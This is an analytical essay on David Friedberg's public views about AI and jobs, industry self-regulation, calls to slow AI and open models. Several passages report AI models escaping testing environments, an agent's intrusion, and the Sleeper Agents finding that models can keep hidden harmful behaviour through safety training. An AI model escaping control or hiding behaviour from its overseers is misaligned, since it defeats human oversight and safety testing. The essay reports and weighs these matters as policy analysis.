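On *The Diary of a CEO*, Friedberg accused people who predict the end of work of "deep arrogance", though he also said "I could be wrong". The accusation has some force against anyone who claims to know which jobs will exist in twenty years. But Friedberg cannot know either, and he had said on *All-In* that it is hard to be specific about what is coming. He should therefore be less confident that there will be many new jobs, or that people will do them better than machines.

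Friedberg himself named the weakest premise, that people will choose to move to new jobs. He had defended it to Williamson in April by saying that everyone is born with some capacity to act for themselves, and that schools, employers and governments have trained people out of it. His evidence was the number of Americans who make money from TikTok, Instagram and Etsy, which few would have predicted 15 years ago. Williamson suspected that some people would have too little of this capacity, and Friedberg's examples can't settle the question because they leave out people who tried and failed.

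New York's taxis, which Friedberg also brought up, are a fair test. He had told *All-In* that people took up driving for Uber because it paid better than their previous work and gave them more control over their time. Far more people came to drive passengers for a living in New York, and customers got cheaper and easier rides. But the city had long required every yellow cab to carry a medallion, a permit in limited supply, and drivers had borrowed heavily to buy them. Medallions sold for more than $1 million in 2014. Within about four years many were worth less than $200,000, and hundreds of owners went bankrupt. Uber was only partly to blame, because reckless lending had inflated the price. Owners could have switched to driving for Uber at any time, but they would still have owed the money. In 2021 the city agreed to a rescue that cut many of the loans to $170,000.

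Friedberg also said he would change his mind if wages fell while unemployment rose. He deserves credit for offering a test, and the latest American figures do not meet it. Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that unemployment fell to 4.0% in November 2026. Hourly pay rose by 3% over the year, but prices rose by 3.7%, so the average worker's pay bought slightly less than before.

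Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, and the government lowered its earlier job figures for September and October by 78,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Unemployment fell only because people left the workforce, which shrank by a million over the year. People who give up looking for work do not count as unemployed, so AI could put many people out of work without causing the rise in unemployment that would alarm Friedberg.

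There is little sign that AI caused November's losses. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) pointed to interest rates and inflation. The biggest fall Rainey reported was 31,000 jobs in leisure and hospitality, where few people work at a screen. Manufacturing gained 13,000 jobs with help from spending on AI, the kind of effect Friedberg predicted. An ordinary recession could also lower wages and raise unemployment, so his test might be met for reasons unrelated to AI. The gap among young workers would be an earlier signal, and the Stanford economists now update their figures for it monthly.

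## Calls to slow AI down, misuse and open models, 2025–2026

By 2025 the hosts of *All-In* were arguing about the people who warn of AI doom as much as about AI itself. The 31 May 2025 episode spent nearly 24 minutes on what its notes called "The AI Doomer Ecosystem". Sacks, then AI czar, described a close network of Anthropic, former Biden officials and effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to calculate how money can do the most good. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, had funded many AI safety groups through a grant-maker called Open Philanthropy. Its former head, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Amodei's sister Daniela, a co-founder of Anthropic. Sacks said the network wanted worldwide control of computing power and was scaring the public to get it. Palihapitiya suspected a commercial motive, because Anthropic's warnings seemed to coincide with its fundraising.

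Friedberg made neither charge and named no company, funder or safety group. He said that any great change in society leaves a vacuum, and that people rush to fill it by claiming to be cleverer or more moral than everyone else. "Typically fear is a great way of getting into power," he added. Calacanis later said that all his co-hosts' opinions could be true at once, which makes it easy to attribute claims to Friedberg that he didn't make.

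The family and funding ties are real, although Sacks spoke of Karnofsky as still handing out the money months after Karnofsky had gone to work for Anthropic. Safety groups also pursue their political aim openly, by lobbying for regulation. Sacks pressed the charge harder than any other host, but he thought the warnings were sincere. When Palihapitiya asked whether these people believed in the danger only while raising money, Sacks answered that they believed it "all the time". He also accepted that there was some risk of a superintelligence escaping human control.

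Friedberg's remark about fear also applies to politicians who warn about China. He came close to saying so in the same episode, when he told Sacks that the AI race between countries was "a false narrative", much like the alarm about jobs. He argued that nobody asks who won the industrial revolution, because its benefits spread everywhere. Sacks replied that armies will use AI too, and that governments put power ahead of prosperity. Sacks is more accurate about how governments will behave. But if Friedberg is right that there is no finish line, America would lose little by falling a few months behind, and the most common objection to slowing down would be much weaker.

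### A regulator run by the industry

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body for AI, modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. AI companies would fund the body, independent experts would run it and the federal government would oversee it. Frontier labs would submit each model 30 days before release to be tested for risks in cybersecurity, national security and biology. Submission would be voluntary at first and mandatory later. The body could also coordinate a slowdown.

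Friedberg explained the plan to listeners on 18 July and called it "kind of a very elegant solution", according to the transcript in StationLM's *Can the AI Industry Regulate Itself?* (2026). He said the industry recognised the need for "some degree of oversight and checkpoints". He liked that experts could keep changing the tests, because California's legislators had tried to write requirements that were out of date a year later. He now supported having outsiders examine the strongest models before their public release, whereas in 2023 he had mostly stressed how hard AI would be to regulate.

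The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA and approves its rules. Friedberg got this detail wrong when he said that FINRA answers to committees of Congress and that the industry's plan "doesn't actually hand stuff over to the government". Sacks pointed out FINRA's connection to the SEC and expected a "huge food fight" over which part of government would supervise an AI version.

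Sacks set five conditions for supporting the plan. The body must give seats to start-ups and open-source developers, review only models that advance the state of the art, consider only catastrophic risks, begin as a voluntary scheme, and take the place of any new government agency. Friedberg's list of things to test for included "social manipulation", which the limit to catastrophic risks would probably rule out. But according to StationLM's labelling, Friedberg firmly agreed with Sacks that the body "can't restrict open source".

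That exemption would be awkward because a company can switch off or change a closed model if it discovers a problem, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. If a 30-day test is useful at all, it is most useful for a powerful model whose developer is about to publish the weights. The body could protect small developers by testing only the few open models that reach the frontier, and doing so for free.

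Amodei wanted an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but Sacks preferred self-regulation. He compared the proposed agency to the DMV, the office where Americans queue for driving licences, and complained that the Boeing 737 Max had taken about five years to certify. The 737 Max is a poor example for his case, because two of them crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after the FAA had let Boeing do much of the safety assessment itself. Kahn (2026) countered in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

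Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research group FAR.AI, has a similar worry about voluntary commitments. In The Cognitive Revolution's *AI in the AM* (2026), he said they tempt labs to grade their own homework, and joked that no lab ever seems to rate its own model high-risk. He was exaggerating, because in 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI released models under the stricter safeguards they had reserved for models that might help with biological weapons. But both companies decided for themselves when those safeguards applied. The body Hassabis proposed would improve on that only if its experts could fail a model that an important member wanted to sell.

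### The labs ask to slow down

All-In returned to the subject two weeks later, when the labs' own warnings were in the news. The episode notes list 27 minutes under the heading "Frontier Labs say 'SLOW DOWN AI'". There was a commercial reason to doubt the labs' sincerity, since a company facing a cheaper rival might welcome a rule that slowed everyone. According to StationLM's summary of the episode, the Chinese model Kimi cost 80–90% less than frontier models and was taking business customers from Anthropic.

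There were also reasons to take the labs seriously. *Three More AI Hacking Incidents, and a Push to 'Pace the Frontier'*, a podcast episode from the Washington think tank CSIS, points listeners to Anthropic's investigation of three real-world incidents in its cybersecurity tests. It also lists a technical account of an intrusion by a frontier lab's agent, written by Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. Sebastian Mallaby, the host of CFR's *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*, said OpenAI had admitted that two of its models escaped from their testing environment. Such incidents are embarrassing for a company to publish about its own products, which suggests the labs were not only trying to look powerful.

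Friedberg's clearest concession came in this debate. On *All-In*, a speaker whose voice matches his proposed to "steel man", or make the strongest case for, a lab leader who sees dangerous capabilities in testing. A lab tests its models before anyone else can use them, so its staff could be the first to find that a model can break into a well-defended network. They might then ask for a slowdown because of what they had seen, even if the request also suited the company. This possibility doesn't fit well with Sacks's theory about politics or Palihapitiya's about fundraising.

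Friedberg's offer to steel-man the lab leader's view shows only that he thought it deserved a fair hearing, since people often steel-man a view they are about to reject. The example also concerns what a model can do. A model that can attack a power grid is dangerous in the hands of a criminal even if it obeys every instruction, so someone could accept the whole case and still think loss of control far-fetched.

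### Whether anyone could stop it

On *The Diary of a CEO*, around the end of August, Bartlett read out warnings from AI leaders that the technology could cause human extinction. Friedberg then discussed whether anyone should or could stop AI, arguing that nobody can withdraw an invention, that other countries would carry on if America stopped, and that data centres would move abroad.

Bartlett had read out a prediction, but Friedberg responded to a proposal. Explaining why a danger can't be prevented doesn't show that the danger isn't real. His answer may still be good policy advice, so each part of it is worth testing.

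People can stop making things, even though they rarely forget how. Chemists still know how to produce CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer, but almost every country gave them up under a treaty signed in 1987. That was easier than limiting AI would be, because a few companies made most of the gases and had substitutes to sell. Most proposals to slow AI are also more modest than withdrawing the technology. The pause letter, for example, would have left GPT-4 in use.

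Friedberg's second point, about other countries, is harder to answer, and Sacks had given the best reason for it in May 2025. He said the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to limit nuclear weapons once the technology had stopped improving, whereas a lead of even six months in AI could be a major advantage, so neither America nor China would dare to slow down. But in 1972 the two superpowers agreed to limit missile defences while their engineers were still developing them. That agreement was easier to verify than one on AI would be, because each side could count the other's launch sites from space, while inspectors would find it harder to tell what a data centre was computing. Friedberg's point is a strong argument against an American pause, but a weaker one against an agreement that includes China.

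The claim about data centres depends on what a lab would need to move. Friedberg had apparently made the same argument on *All-In* on 21 August. Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026) credits him with saying that a lab could relocate to a lightly regulated country and would need only chips, power and an internet connection. Summify's page of the same title (2026) reports the argument without naming the speaker.

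Chips are a large exception. American companies design most of the best ones, factories in Taiwan make them, and the most advanced factories depend on machines from a single Dutch company. The US government has already used this control to decide where data centres go. Sacks complained in May 2025 that the Biden administration had refused to let the Gulf states have chips and was driving them towards China. His complaint is good evidence that limits on chips have an effect, but also a warning that they can push countries towards China. The US government could use the same limits to keep chips from an American lab that moved to the Gulf to avoid the law.

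Large training runs can therefore still be limited, as they could in 2023. A limit would be imperfect, because smugglers would move chips and China would improve its own. It could still gain some time, which is all that most people who ask for a slowdown want.

Shortform also credits Friedberg with a subtler argument. Once AI can improve itself without human help, he reportedly said, reviewing models in stages will be obsolete, so America should make sure the labs stay within its borders. He is right that a government can oversee a lab at home more easily than one in Kazakhstan. But a government that never makes a rule for fear that the labs will leave has no more control over them than Kazakhstan would. And if self-improving AI will move too fast for any regulator, that is a reason to set the rules before it arrives. Friedberg also expects much the same rapid self-improvement as the people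 he disagrees with, and it is the first step in Coxon's argument about losing control.

### Open models and DNA printers

Friedberg responded to concerns about misuse by comparing open models to DNA printers, machines that build DNA from a sequence typed into a computer. Biologists use these printers to develop medicines, but a malicious person might try to make something harmful with them. He believes both technologies will do more good than harm if people build defences. He supported this with three factual claims, none of which is quite right.

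He described DNA synthesis as unconstrained, but many of the largest suppliers have screened both orders and customers since 2009 under a voluntary agreement. In 2024 the US government told scientists with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen, though in May 2025 Trump ordered officials to rewrite that policy. The checks have gaps, because a supplier outside these arrangements may not screen at all. They still weaken the comparison with open models. If DNA printing has caused no disaster so far, that may be partly because companies turn suspicious orders away, and no company can do this when someone runs a downloaded model at home.

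Friedberg also said that downloaded weights cannot hide harmful behaviour. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) showed that a language model can behave well under ordinary conditions while keeping harmful behaviour that standard safety training fails to remove. Openness does help researchers look for such problems, and Palihapitiya made this more careful argument on 21 August, when he said outsiders can watch how an open model reasons but have to take a closed company's word for it.

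The last claim, that Chinese open models match the best American ones, was an exaggeration if he meant to include closed models. StationLM's summary of the July episode describes open-weight and cheaper models, including Kimi, as "rapidly closing the gap" with the best closed ones, which means a gap remained.

Defenders have until open models catch up with closed ones. When a closed model can find serious flaws in software, its maker can warn the software's owners and help them fix it. Once open models catch up, anyone can download an equally capable one. A gap of a few months is enough time to fix a popular web browser, but probably not the computers in every hospital and waterworks. It is also a short time to prepare for a biological threat. Drug companies developed COVID vaccines faster than any earlier vaccine, but regulators authorised the first only about eleven months after scientists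 published the virus's genetic sequence.

Friedberg's argument therefore depends mostly on his condition that people build defences. Open models help defenders too, particularly small organisations that can't afford the best closed ones, and a ban in America would leave Chinese models on the internet. Nvidia argued for open models in a letter to American policymakers, but it sells chips both to the people who run them and to the closed labs. None of this guarantees that the defences will be ready in time. Someone has to pay for vaccine factories and repairs to old software, and the people who publish a model's weights have no obligation to pay for either.

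### How firmly Friedberg holds these views

Friedberg is most definite about what he thinks cannot be done. He treats stopping AI as impossible, and the 18 July remark about open source, if it was his, allowed no exceptions. He spoke warmly but more cautiously about self-regulation, saying only that Hassabis's plan "could actually solve that problem". His optimism about misuse depends on defences that do not all exist yet. The steel man was an offer to argue someone else's case.

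Near the end of the May 2025 discussion, Friedberg said, "Yes, there is risk." He was talking about rivalry between countries, though out of context the remark sounds like an admission about AI doom. He immediately added that if AI kept improving at the same pace, "I think we're in a pretty good place." People who fear losing control of AI expect the same pace but are frightened by it.
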